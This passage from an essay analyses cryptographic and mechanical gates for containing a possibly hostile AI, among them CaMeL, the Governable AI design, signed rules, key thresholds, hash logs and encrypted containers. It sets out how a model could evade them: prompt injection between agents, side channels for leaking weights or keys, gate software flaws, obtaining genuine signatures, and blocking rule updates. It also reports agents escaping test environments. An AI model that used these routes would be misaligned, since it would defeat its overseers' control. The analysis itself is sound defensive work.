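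*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on groups of agents that hand tasks to each other, running five language models through 949 attacked tasks each. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when every agent used it, even with the security policies switched off. The rate fell most for GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, but the paper warns against reading much into this, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested.

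The attacks that still succeeded all exploited the point where one agent passes work to another. In a demonstration, the user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the details to an outside address. The agent that read the database treated the instruction as data, and so did the coordinating agent. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its message to a third agent, which treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted instruction. The third agent sent the details to both Julie and the outside address. When the researchers made agents pass instructions and data separately, none of the attacks in the benchmark succeeded.

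### What the protection costs

CaMeL's protection prevents agents from completing some tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks while keeping task performance comparable, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a larger loss when they reran it on 16 banking tasks, three times each. Without the policy checks, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks with one language model and 70.8% with another. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% with either model. Each figure has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points because there were so few tasks, but a drop this large is hard to dismiss. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences.

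Some of the lost tasks conflict with the policies. If a user says "pay the bill in this file", the file has to determine the payment, and a strict policy forbids untrusted data to do that. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planning model can mark chosen data as trusted before reading it. With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 75% of the tasks. Across three language models, attackers succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file. Removing the agent's ability to mark data as trusted would stop that attack, but in tests with two of the models it also cut the share of completed tasks by 10 to 13 percentage points.

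All these systems protect a cooperative agent from hostile text, but in the example of the company and its model, the danger is the model itself. An uncooperative planning model can write a forbidden step into the program even if it never sees hostile text. Only the policy checks before each tool call can then block that step, and they are the part of CaMeL that most reduces the number of tasks completed.

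### The Governable AI design

Wang and colleagues' Governable AI design is meant to withstand an AI system that is trying to cause a catastrophe and has complete knowledge of the design, including its source code. In their example of a self-driving car, the AI runs on one computer, and a second computer, the controller, sits between the AI and the actuators that steer, brake and drive the wheels. The AI has no connection to the actuators and can only send commands to the controller.

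A rule module on the controller takes the AI's command, the current rules and the state of the car, and passes on a command that complies. For example, if the AI asks for a steering angle that is too sharp for the current speed, the module substitutes the largest angle allowed. This is often better than blocking the command, since a car that does nothing as it approaches a wall isn't safe. Ray proved that being able to substitute actions doesn't let a gate enforce any additional rules, but it can preserve more of the system's useful behaviour.

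The module must be deterministic, and its rules may not use recursion or probabilities. Its inputs come from a limited range, so engineers can test or prove its behaviour along every path. Experts in the field, such as traffic regulators, write the rules in something close to ordinary language, and software translates them into a form the module can apply.

An official digitally signs each set of rules on a computer that stays offline, using a private key that never leaves a chip inside a USB device. The module checks the signature before it loads the rules, so if an AI altered them on the way, the module would reject them. The controller checks the module's signature in the same way when it loads the module.

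The operating system must also give the module exclusive access to the actuators. In the prototype, a few lines of code inside Linux block every other program from opening the connection to them, even programs with full administrator rights. When the researchers tested this with another program, Linux blocked it. Linux also blocked a rule module that they had altered from running.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the module by having GPT-4o-mini plan routes across small maps of road squares and impassable squares. They generated ten random maps of each size and tested them ten times. On its own, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 90% of tests on 3×3 maps, 70% on 5×5 maps and 10% on 7×7 maps. With the module checking each step, it succeeded in every test.

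The module guaranteed only that the route stayed on the road. A gate that blocked every move would have guaranteed the same, but the route would never have reached the destination. Reaching it depended on GPT-4o-mini, which received an explanation after each illegal move and tried again until it proposed a legal one. The rule was also unusually easy to write, because every square either was a road or wasn't. GPT-4o-mini made many mistakes but did not try to break into the controller, so the perfect score is little evidence that the design could contain a hostile superintelligence, which is its purpose.

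### What the proof assumes

For that threat, Wang and colleagues rely on a mathematical proof that every command reaching the car is acceptable. The argument is short:

1. Assume that a set of rules exists which turns any command, in any situation, into an acceptable one.
2. Define the rule module as software that applies such rules exactly.
3. Show from the properties of hashes and digital signatures that the controller is running the signed module with the signed rules.
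4. Conclude that every command the module passes on is acceptable.

The argument uses cryptography in its third step, to show that the rules are enforced. The first step assumes that any action the rules allow is acceptable, and the conclusion repeats that assumption. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave the quality of the rules to others, and they expect people to keep updating them. The assumption is fairly plausible for a car, because much of safe driving depends on speeds, angles and distances. For the harm rule, nobody knows how to write a set of rules that would satisfy the assumption.

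The second step assumes that the module has no flaws. Thorough testing might justify that assumption for a few hundred lines of code, but the signature check can't, because it shows only that nobody has altered the software since an official signed it. For example, genuine, unaltered copies of the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL contained a flaw called Heartbleed for about two years. It let strangers read parts of a server's memory, which could include its private keys. An attacker who exploits such a flaw in a running program need not change the stored file, so the file would still pass the check at the next start.

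This matters most for the operating system, Linux. The proof doesn't model it, and the accompanying security analysis treats attacks on it as blocked because special hardware checks its signature. But Linux controls which programs can reach the actuators, so it belongs to the trusted base along with the rule module. Anderson considered a far smaller operating system too large to analyse completely. The Linux kernel, the core of the system, has tens of millions of lines of source code, although a car's controller would use only a fraction of them.

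The separate controller gives the design some protection because the AI can't run its own programs there. To attack the controller, the AI would need a flaw it could exploit just by sending commands. Engineers could make such an attack harder by replacing the network connection with a simple link that carries only a few numbers at a time.

The proof also does not cover physical attacks. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that solders a wire from the AI's output to the actuators, bypassing the controller. An AI inside a car probably has no such robot, but a model that can spend $10,000 a day could pay someone to do the soldering. The proof also assumes that the controller has correct information about the state of the car, so a rule about keeping a safe distance will fail if the radar reports the wrong distance.

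### Keeping the weights in the building

To enforce the weights rule, a gate can limit how fast data leaves the building instead of trying to recognise the weights. If a device on the building's only outgoing cable lets through at most 100 kilobytes per second, one terabyte of weights would take about 116 days to leave.

The limit would still allow roughly 16,000 words of plain text a second, enough for about 300 conversations in which the model writes 50 words a second. Images, video and large files would be a problem. The device doesn't need to interpret the data it lets through, so it can be very simple.

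But the cap only delays a leak. A copy compressed to a quarter of the size would leave in 29 days if it took up the whole connection, though the model couldn't answer customers during that time and someone would notice. If the model could hide its data in only 1% of the traffic, sending out the full terabyte would take almost 32 years. The cap also has to cover every exit, because an employee could carry a terabyte past the device in a minute on a pocket-sized drive.

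A data cap protects the weights because they are so large, but it does almost nothing to protect small secrets. A 256-bit private key is only 32 bytes long, so it could leak in less than a thousandth of a second under the same cap.

Butler Lampson described the general difficulty in 1973 and named it the confinement problem. A customer lets someone else's program work on confidential data, such as tax records, and wants to be sure the program passes nothing to anyone else. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the program could hide a few digits of the data in the bill it sends for its services. It could also signal a 1 by keeping the processor busy and a 0 by leaving it idle, which another program on the same machine could detect by measuring its own speed.

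The second trick uses a side channel, an unintended path by which information leaves a system. Engineers can narrow some of these channels by making a program release its answers at fixed times, so that the delay doesn't show how much computation each answer took, though every answer then takes as long as the slowest one. They can also stop programs from sharing a processor, which requires more hardware. But almost anything that two programs share can carry a signal, including memory, network connections and electrical power, and so can the wording of the model's ordinary answers. Nobody can be sure that a list of such channels is complete.

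CaMeL had a leak of this kind. According to Garby and colleagues, it retries a task when an attempt fails, and whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret. One attempt reveals only a yes or no, which is usually harmless, but an attacker who can cause many attempts can recover the whole secret one bit at a time.

How much a side channel matters depends on the size of what is being protected. At ten bits a second, leaking a terabyte of model weights would take about 25,000 years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take only 26 seconds. Narrowing side channels therefore protects weights well but passwords poorly. Even for weights, someone has to find the channels first. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the traditional approach of listing the channels and reducing how much each can carry may not be enough as agents become more strategic.

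### Flaws in the gate itself

A capable model may not need a side channel if it can find a flaw in the gate's software. Schneier's *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (2026) contrasts software with cryptography, where adding one bit to a key takes the defender almost no extra work but doubles the attacker's. Software defenders have no such advantage, and a newly discovered flaw can favor the attacker overnight. Schneier writes that AI has shown a superhuman ability to find and exploit software flaws. He thinks it will probably become similarly good at repairing them, and he doesn't know which side will gain more. He gives no measurements, but his expert judgement weakens the argument that a gate can be trusted because it has survived twenty years of attacks by people.

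Test environments are also gates. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems.

Defenders of mechanical enforcement reply that a gate can be very small. Suppose, for illustration, that careful programmers leave one exploitable flaw in every 10,000 lines of code. A system of a million lines would then have about 100 flaws, and a model that is good at finding them needs only one. A gate of 500 lines would most likely have none, in which case even superhuman skill at finding flaws wouldn't help the model. The overseers could also use AI systems to search the gate for flaws before they install it.

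With a program that small, engineers can go further and prove that it matches its specification. Garby and colleagues did this for the interpreter that runs their agent, using Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks the proofs. They believe it is the first software for running language-model agents with such a guarantee. The guarantee holds even for a program written by a hostile model, as long as the program never marks untrusted data as trusted. Developers still have to label every source of data correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

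A gate's minimum size depends on the rule it enforces. A spending counter could run on a dedicated chip with no operating system. CaMeL's policies need an interpreter that tracks the origin of every piece of data, and this tracking is easy to get wrong. In a simplified version of an error that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL, a program sets a public note to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if a customer's balance is low. The interpreter marks the note as secret when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the program doesn't change the note, so it stays public and anyone who reads it learns that the customer is rich.

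## Signatures, key thresholds and commitments

Whoever is allowed to change a gate's rules controls what it permits, even if the gate itself is flawless. If the model in the example company could raise its own daily limit to $10 million, the gate would enforce the new limit just as it enforced the old one. The company can't freeze the rules, because its needs change and rule writers make mistakes. The gate therefore has to check that each change comes from someone authorised to make it. A digital signature makes this check a calculation, so the persuasiveness of a request has no effect on the result.

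### What "unforgeable" means

Cryptographers define an unforgeable signature through a game between a forger and a verifier. Wang and colleagues rely on the standard version, which has the name "unforgeability under chosen message attack":

1. The verifier creates a private key and the matching public key, and gives the forger the public key.
2. The forger picks any message and receives a valid signature on it. It can do this millions of times, choosing each message after studying all the signatures it already has.
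3. The forger presents a new message, one it never asked the verifier to sign, together with a signature. It wins if the signature passes the check.

A signature scheme is unforgeable if no forger with a feasible amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a message that has not already been signed. For example, a forger who has collected signatures on every whole-dollar spending limit from $1 to $10,000 must still be unable to produce one for $10,001.

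Whether a real scheme meets the definition depends on hardness assumptions, which sometimes weaken. For example, Anthropic reported an improved attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, on the signature scheme HAWK.

In the game that defines signature security, the forger has no access to the private key, and a signature made at the forger's request doesn't count as a win. In a company, though, such a signature could be a disaster, because a model that gets an official to sign a $10 million limit has a genuine signature without having to forge one.

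### The path of a signed rule

Suppose the company wants to raise the limit from $10,000 to $12,000 a day. The first five steps below follow the procedure in the Governable AI design, and the sixth guards against the reuse of old rules.

1. An official writes the new rule in a file, marked as version 8, and loads it onto a signing computer that stays offline.
2. The signing computer calculates the hash of the file.
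3. A chip in the official's USB key signs the hash with the private key.
4. Someone copies the file and the signature to the gate. They can use an ordinary network, because the next step detects any tampering on the way.
5. The gate calculates the hash of the file it received and checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer built in.
6. The gate compares version numbers. It is running version 7, so it accepts version 8 and stores the new number.

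The chip can only create a key pair, export the public key and sign a hash, so even malicious software on the signing computer can't request a copy of the private key.

But the official cannot read the rule from its hash, so they must trust the signing computer to send the chip the hash of the rule shown on the screen. A compromised computer could display a limit of $12,000 while the chip signs a limit of $12 million. Wang and colleagues consider this attack and respond by having special hardware check the signing computer's software. The official could also check the finished signature against the rule on a second, unrelated computer. This would expose a swapped rule, but not an extra signature that the first computer had secretly requested at the same time.

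Version numbers are necessary because a signature stays valid after the version it signed is replaced. If version 3 allowed $50,000 a day during a busy month, a model that kept a copy could send it to the gate later, and the signature would still pass the check. The version number blocks this only if the latest version number stored in the gate can't decrease. If an engineer restores the gate from a backup made when version 2 was in force, the gate will accept version 3 again. A hardware counter that can only increase prevents this.

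### Requiring several keys

If the official holds the only signing key, a thief who steals it can write the rules, and if the official loses it, nobody can issue new ones. A key threshold reduces both risks. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, the gate stores five public keys and accepts a new rule only if it carries valid signatures from at least three of the key holders.

Suppose changing the rules requires three of five keys, and each key independently has a 5% chance of being stolen by an attacker over the period in question. The chance that the attacker steals a particular set of three keys and no others is 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.000113. There are ten such sets, so the chance of exactly three stolen keys is about 0.00113. The cases with four or five stolen keys add another 0.00003. The attacker therefore has about a 0.12% chance of being able to change the rules, compared with 5% if one key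 controlled them.

If three of the five holders lose their keys, only two can still sign, and nobody can change the rules again. One column of the table is based on an assumed 5% chance that each key is stolen, and the other on an assumed 5% chance that each key is lost.

| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker can change the rules | Chance that nobody can change the rules |
|---|---|---|
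| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body of academic cryptographers, is an example of the last row. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the online votes. Decryption required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to hold the election again. It chose a 2-of-3 threshold for the new vote, which tolerates one lost part but also lets two trustees collude.

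If the company lost too many of the spending gate's keys, the old limit would stay in force, which may be tolerable for a while. The company could eventually replace the device with one that has new public keys. But anyone who can replace the device can also set the rules without any signatures, so the company has to guard the device as carefully as the keys.

All the figures in the table assume that thefts are independent. Suppose the five chips come from the same manufacturer, and there is a 1% chance that they share a flaw that exposes every key. The attacker's chance of success then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Adding holders would hardly help. A 5-of-9 threshold would cut the risk from independent thefts to about 0.003%, but the 1% risk from the shared flaw would remain. Using chips from different manufacturers would help more. It is harder to make the holders themselves independent,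 since an argument or threat that works on one of them may work on others.

### Choosing who signs

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss who should hold the keys under an agreement between states in which AI chips enforce a common set of rules. In their basic version, a few major states or groups of states act as approvers, and all of them must sign each change.

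Unanimity protects each approver from the others. If a majority were enough, several states could agree on a rule that slows down the type of chip a rival mainly uses. But unanimity also delays a new restriction until the approver least worried about the risk agrees to it.

A state might also not want to install a stricter rule once it has been signed. The example company has the same problem if the model can block messages to the gate, because the gate would then keep applying the old rule. A version number doesn't help, since the gate never receives the new version. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each set of rules a limited lifetime, such as three months. When that time runs out, the chip stops working until its owner installs a current version. This requires a clock in the device that the owner can't set back.

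If rules expire, any approver could eventually shut down all the chips by refusing to sign anything. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the lifetime of the current rules. But an approver could then sign a strict new version in public and, with enough partners, secretly sign an extension of the old one for its own data centers. Chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. One possible remedy is to keep each approver's private key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting documents. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

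They also consider a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. This would protect chip owners from abusive new demands, but it would prevent states from tightening the rules when they discover a new danger. A company restraining its own model might prefer the opposite arrangement, requiring one signature to lower the spending limit and three to raise it. A gate can easily check that a $9,000 limit is stricter than a $10,000 one, but there may be no simple test for which of two long sets of rules is stricter when they differ in many places.

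### Fixing something in advance

Signatures don't stop the rightful key holders from quietly changing something and denying it later. Commitments address that problem, so they mostly restrain developers and overseers rather than the model. A commitment must be hiding, meaning that nobody can feasibly learn anything about the data from the published value, and binding, meaning that the publisher can't feasibly find different data that matches the value.

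Suppose an auditor writes 500 questions to test a model for dangerous knowledge. If the developer sees them beforehand, it can train the model to do well on those questions. If the auditor keeps them secret until the results are out, the developer may suspect that the auditor swapped some of them afterwards. So the auditor publishes a commitment to the questions before the test, made the same way as a digital sealed bid, and reveals the questions afterwards. Anyone can then confirm that they haven't changed.

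The same procedure works for the text of a rule. A company could commit to the exact limits its gate applies, keep them hidden from the model for a year, and then show that it hadn't changed them. A developer can also publish the hash of the weights that a regulator tested. An inspector can later hash the weights on the developer's servers, and the result will differ if even one of the billions of numbers has changed. The inspector still needs some assurance that the developer uses those weights to serve customers.

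Anthropic (2026) uses commitments when Claude finds a security flaw in open-source software. It first publishes only the date and the hash of a document describing the flaw. It releases the document after the software's maintainers have had time to repair the flaw, and anyone can then check the document against the hash. Until then, attackers learn nothing useful from the hash, because they would have to guess the document's exact text, including a detailed description of the flaw and the steps for reproducing it.

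Binding applies to each commitment separately, so a developer could commit to twenty different test sets, run its model on all of them, and reveal only the one with the best result. Readers can detect this if they can see that nineteen commitments remain unopened. Anthropic's stated policy is never to remove a hash from its list, even when it withdraws a finding. But readers who didn't save earlier copies of the list have to trust that policy, because they couldn't tell whether a hash had disappeared.

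### Logs that can only grow

A hash tree makes such a disappearance detectable without anyone saving the whole list. Suppose the spending gate has logged 1,048,576 (2²⁰) proposals. The computer that keeps the log hashes every entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. It repeats the pairing and hashing until, after 20 rounds in total, a single hash remains, called the root. Changing any entry changes its hash, then the hash of its pair, and so on up to the root.

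To prove that an $800 payment is in the log, the log's keeper supplies the entry and the 20 hashes that were combined with its branch, one from each round. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with the 20 hashes in order, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 640 bytes, and doubling the size of the log adds one more hash. To fake a proof, the keeper would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

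A proof of similar length can show that today's log contains everything in yesterday's log, in the same order, with new entries only at the end. An auditor who has kept yesterday's root can therefore detect any deletion. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose false certificates of a website's identity.

Someone outside the model's reach has to store the roots. They also have to compare the roots, because a dishonest keeper could maintain two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to a regulator. A keeper that publishes a root every hour can still alter the entries made since the last one without leaving a trace. An auditor also can't use the tree to detect events that were never logged or entries that were false from the start.

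A log like this exposes a change but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the model finds a flaw in the gate, sends $80,000 to a stranger and deletes the entry. At the next check, the auditor will see that an entry is missing, but by then the money may be gone. The auditor can't reconstruct the entry from the root, because a hash can only be used to confirm data, so the entry is lost unless someone kept a copy.

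### Agreements that run on a shared ledger

A blockchain is a shared ledger. Many computers each keep a copy and update it under the same rules, so no single operator can rewrite it. The ledger can also store programs that hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. These programs are the best-known descendants of Szabo's smart contracts, and they handle transfers, trades and loans without a person approving each one.

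Such a program directly controls only the assets on the ledger. If all of the example model's money sat in a program that released at most $10,000 a day, the ledger would enforce the spending rule. A developer could also back a promise not to exceed the compute rule's limit with a deposit of $50 million, which it would forfeit if three of five auditors signed a statement that it had broken the promise. The program could take the deposit but couldn't stop the training run, and it would depend entirely on the auditors to report a violation.

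The code is also exposed to attack, because anyone can read it and a successful attack pays immediately. In a study Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on copies of such programs in a simulator. Their main test used 405 programs that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Between them, ten AI models exploited 207 of these programs and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

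The models might have read about some of these attacks during training. Among the programs first attacked after the models' training data ended, the agents exploited 19, worth $4.6 million. They also searched 2,849 recently published programs with no known flaws and found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total.

The 51% success rate in the main test doesn't apply to ordinary programs, since the researchers chose only programs with flaws. Two discoveries in 2,849 programs is more reassuring, but that result comes from 2025 models. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview outperformed all the other models it evaluated on an updated version of the test. None of these attacks required a forged signature; the ledger ran the programs exactly as written, including their mistakes.

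### Running an AI under encryption

All the mechanisms so far control what an AI system can change. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposed containing the system itself by running it entirely in encrypted form. This relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it.

In a simplified example, someone wants a clerk to add two salaries, $3,000 and $4,000, without seeing them. She adds a secret number, 517, to each and gives the clerk 3,517 and 4,517. The clerk returns the sum, 8,034, and she subtracts 517 twice to get $7,000. This disguise is easy to break and fails for most other calculations. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) described a secure scheme that works for any calculation and keeps the result encrypted until someone uses the private key.

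Christiano applied this to an AI system that nobody trusts but that might solve a valuable problem:

1. The overseers encrypt the AI's program and all the information it needs, and run it on a computer that doesn't have the private key.
2. After a fixed time, they delete the AI and run an automatic test on its answer, which is still encrypted.
3. They decrypt a single bit, which shows whether the answer passed.
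4. If it passed, they decrypt what the test approved and nothing else. If it failed, they decrypt nothing.

The argument for the container is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the AI's activity had some detectable effect on the outside world, perhaps through heat or radio waves from the processor. An observer could then distinguish a computer running the encrypted AI from one running an encrypted harmless program. But the encryption is supposed to make it infeasible to tell two encrypted programs apart without the key. The guarantee therefore covers even side channels that nobody has thought of.

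It doesn't cover the equipment that uses the private key. Decrypting even one bit involves calculations with the key, and Christiano warns that these calculations could leak the key through radiation to a sufficiently capable AI. He suggests doing them on a quantum computer or using still more elaborate cryptography. The overseers could also divide the key among several people, as the cryptographers did for their election, so that no single person could let the AI out.

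Christiano's main caveat concerns the test. He originally imagined asking the AI to design a successor that could be proved safe, but later conceded that certifying safety this way is probably incredibly difficult. One early commenter thought it very unlikely that people would be able to verify the safety of an AI built by a hostile superintelligence but unable to build a safe one themselves.

The container is more convincing for problems with only one correct answer. If the overseers ask for the prime factors of a large number, in order of size, a simple program can check the answer, and the AI has no choice about what to write. But if they ask for a computer program, thousands may pass the test, and the AI can choose one that also does something else.

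The container would therefore do little for the example company, whose model buys services and writes software all day. The company would have to decrypt every purchase order and program, and each would first have to pass a test, which the gate already handles. Encryption would help with the weights rule, because a stolen copy of the encrypted weights is useless without the key. But the company would still have to protect the key, which even a narrow side channel could leak in seconds.

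Computing on encrypted data is also very slow. In September 2026, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran a small language model on an encrypted input of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, in 366.4 seconds on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Two months later, You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, reported 94.5 seconds for the same input length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, the same computation takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, which an H100 can finish in well under a tenth of a second. On one H100, TurboFHE is therefore around a thousand times slower than unencrypted computation, or more.

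Those times cover only reading the input. The model needs another pass for each token of its answer. If each pass took ten seconds, a 10,000-token answer would take more than a day.

Both systems protect the user's input from the company that runs the model, so they encrypt the input and leave the model's weights readable. Christiano's container would have to encrypt the weights too, which makes each multiplication require more computation. A model whose weights fill a terabyte would be about 60 times as large as the one in these tests. If the AI might be dangerous while it is still learning, its training would have to happen inside the container. At a thousandth of the normal speed, a training run that now takes twelve days would last more than 30 years.

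## Whether cryptography would hold against a far better mathematician

A gate that checks signatures, a log built from hashes and Christiano's encrypted container would all fail if the model could solve certain mathematical problems. Wang and colleagues estimate that 8 billion people, each with a powerful processor, would need 6 × 10^47 years to find a 256-bit key, which suggests that no model could solve these problems. Computers a billion times faster would still need 6 × 10^38 years. Intelligence doesn't help with such a search, because no guess is better than any other.

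The estimate assumes that guessing is the best available method, but there are faster ways to attack the keys behind most digital signatures. *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption*, an essay by a consultant on quantum-safe encryption, puts the best known attack on a 256-bit elliptic-curve key at about 2^128 steps. At one step per clock cycle, the same 8 billion people would need about 3.5 billion years, which is shorter than guessing would take by a factor of more than 10^38. RSA, another common system, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. A 2,048-bit RSA key is roughly as strong as a 112-bit secret key, which the same group could break in about 50,000 years. No attacker today has that much computing power, but a better method would reduce these times again.

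### Why nobody can rule out a shortcut

Nobody has proved, for any practical public-key system, that no better method of breaking it exists. Such a proof would also settle the most famous open question in computer science by showing that P and NP differ, which mathematicians have failed to do since the 1970s. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Anyone can quickly check a signature with the public key, so if P equalled NP, there would also be a quick way to forge one without the private key.

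A proof that P and NP differ would not show that cryptography is safe. A fast method for factoring, which would break RSA, could still exist, because nobody has shown that factoring is among the hardest problems in NP. *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption* therefore overstates the difficulty of cracking RSA in likening it to the difficulty of proving that P equals NP.

The main evidence for a hardness assumption is therefore that many able people have looked for a shortcut and failed. This is good evidence about what people can find, but much weaker evidence about what a system far better at mathematics could find. How much the system's ability could help depends on the kind of cryptography it is trying to break.

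### Guarantees against unlimited computation

Some methods don't rely on a math problem being hard to solve. A one-time pad hides a message by adding random secret digits to it. Suppose the message is 7 and the secret digit is 5. The sender adds them and transmits only the last digit of the sum, 2. Even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can't recover the 7, because each of the ten possible messages would produce a 2 with exactly one secret digit, and all ten secret digits are equally likely.

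Secret sharing divides a key among several people with the same kind of guarantee. To let any two of three people recover a number, someone marks it on the vertical axis of a graph, draws a line through it at a random slope, and gives each person a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two people can use their points to redraw the line and find the number, but one point alone is consistent with every possible number. Real schemes use whole numbers and remainders instead of a drawing.

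A one-time authentication code protects a message from changes. Suppose an official wants to send the spending gate a new limit, and both already hold the same two secret random numbers, 37 and 20. For a limit of $12,000, the official computes 37 × 12 + 20 = 464, divides by 101 and attaches the remainder, 60, as a tag. The gate repeats the calculation and accepts the limit only if the tags match. A model that intercepts the message and changes the 12 to 99 has to guess the new tag. There are 101 pairs of secret numbers that would have produced the tag 60, and each pair gives a different tag for 99. The model's chance is therefore 1 in 101, however good it is at mathematics. With a 128-bit prime number in place of 101, the chance is about 1 in 3 × 10^38.

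Each pair of secret numbers is good for only one message. A gate whose limit changes once a month would need only 120 pairs for ten years of changes, which is less than 4 kilobytes. A one-time pad for a terabyte of weights is much less practical, because it needs a terabyte of random digits that stay secret and never encrypt anything else. The authentication code also requires the gate to hold the same secret as the official, so anyone who reads the gate's memory can write rules.

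Public-key signatures remove that secret from the gate, but they can never be secure against unlimited computation. Anyone with the public key can check whether a signature passes, so a forger with unlimited computing power could privately try every string of the right length until one passed. A forger can't guess a one-time tag this way, because only the gate can check a guess, and it can lock after a few wrong ones.

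Commitments have a similar limit. A scheme can completely prevent readers from discovering the committed document or the publisher from replacing it, but not both. If the published value fits only one document, a reader with unlimited computing power could find that document by trying them all. If the value fits several, a publisher with unlimited computing power could find another one and swap it in.

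### Functions built to scramble

Hashes and block ciphers depend on the fairly modest assumption that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. AES, the most widely used block cipher, scrambles data with a secret key in 10, 12 or 14 rounds. Its designers could make the scrambling very messy, and cryptographers can lengthen the key or add rounds if attacks improve. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), doubts that more intelligence alone will undo this scrambling, though entirely new techniques might.

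Hashes are enough to build digital signatures. Leslie Lamport devised the simplest kind in the 1970s. The signer picks 256 pairs of random numbers and publishes the hash of each number. To sign a rule, the signer hashes it, which gives 256 bits, and reveals one number from each pair, the left for a 0 and the right for a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare them with the published list. To sign a different rule, a forger would need numbers that the signer never revealed, and could get them only by reversing the hash. Signing twice with the same numbers would reveal too many of them, so practical schemes use a hash tree to join many such lists under one public key.

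### Problems with a hidden structure

Two strangers who want to agree on a secret key over a public line seem to need more than scrambling. They need a calculation that is hard to reverse without some extra information. Cryptographers have found only a handful, based on factoring, elliptic curves, error-correcting codes and lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and one hard problem is finding the grid point nearest to a given position. These calculations are useful because of their regularity, which a mathematician could also exploit to break them.

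AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) describes what would remain if every problem of this kind turned out to be easy. It calls the result Minicrypt, the name computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo gave in 1995 to a possible world where scrambling functions work but strangers can't agree on keys in public. Secret-key encryption, hashes and digital signatures would survive, but strangers would have to meet in person or rely on a trusted intermediary to exchange private messages.

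The example company would lose little in Minicrypt. Its gate could check hash-based signatures, its auditors could keep using the same hash trees, and it could encrypt the weights with AES. Christiano's container would have a serious problem, because the practical methods for computing on encrypted data rely on lattices.

### How earlier assumptions failed

In 1977, *Scientific American* published a challenge from the inventors of RSA to factor a 129-digit number. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about this size would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored the challenge number in April 1994, after about eight months of work. Faster computers helped, but most of the gain came from a better factoring method. RSA users could respond with longer keys. The record in 2020 was a 250-digit number, which took about 2,700 years of processor time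 across many machines.

Rivest also designed the hash function MD5, published in 1992. In 2004, a team led by Xiaoyun Wang found two inputs with the same MD5 hash in about an hour on a large computer. Four years later, researchers used 200 game consoles to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate almost any secure website. Some systems kept using MD5. Flame, spyware that researchers discovered in 2012, carried what looked like a valid Microsoft signature because its creators had got Microsoft's system to sign a harmless certificate with the same MD5 hash as their forged one.

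SIKE was a candidate for post-quantum encryption, which runs on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by future quantum computers. A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography with a method that Peter Shor discovered in 1994. SIKE had passed several rounds of NIST's review by 2022, when two researchers published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Longer keys couldn't have fixed the weakness. The attack relied on a theorem from 1997, so the necessary mathematics had been available throughout SIKE's existence.

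MD5 shows that messy functions can fail too, but such failures have become rare. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) named RC4, from 1987, as the last cipher to be catastrophically broken and SHA-1, from 1995, as the last major hash function to be broken, while AES and the newer hash function SHA-2 had held up.

### What AI systems found in 2026

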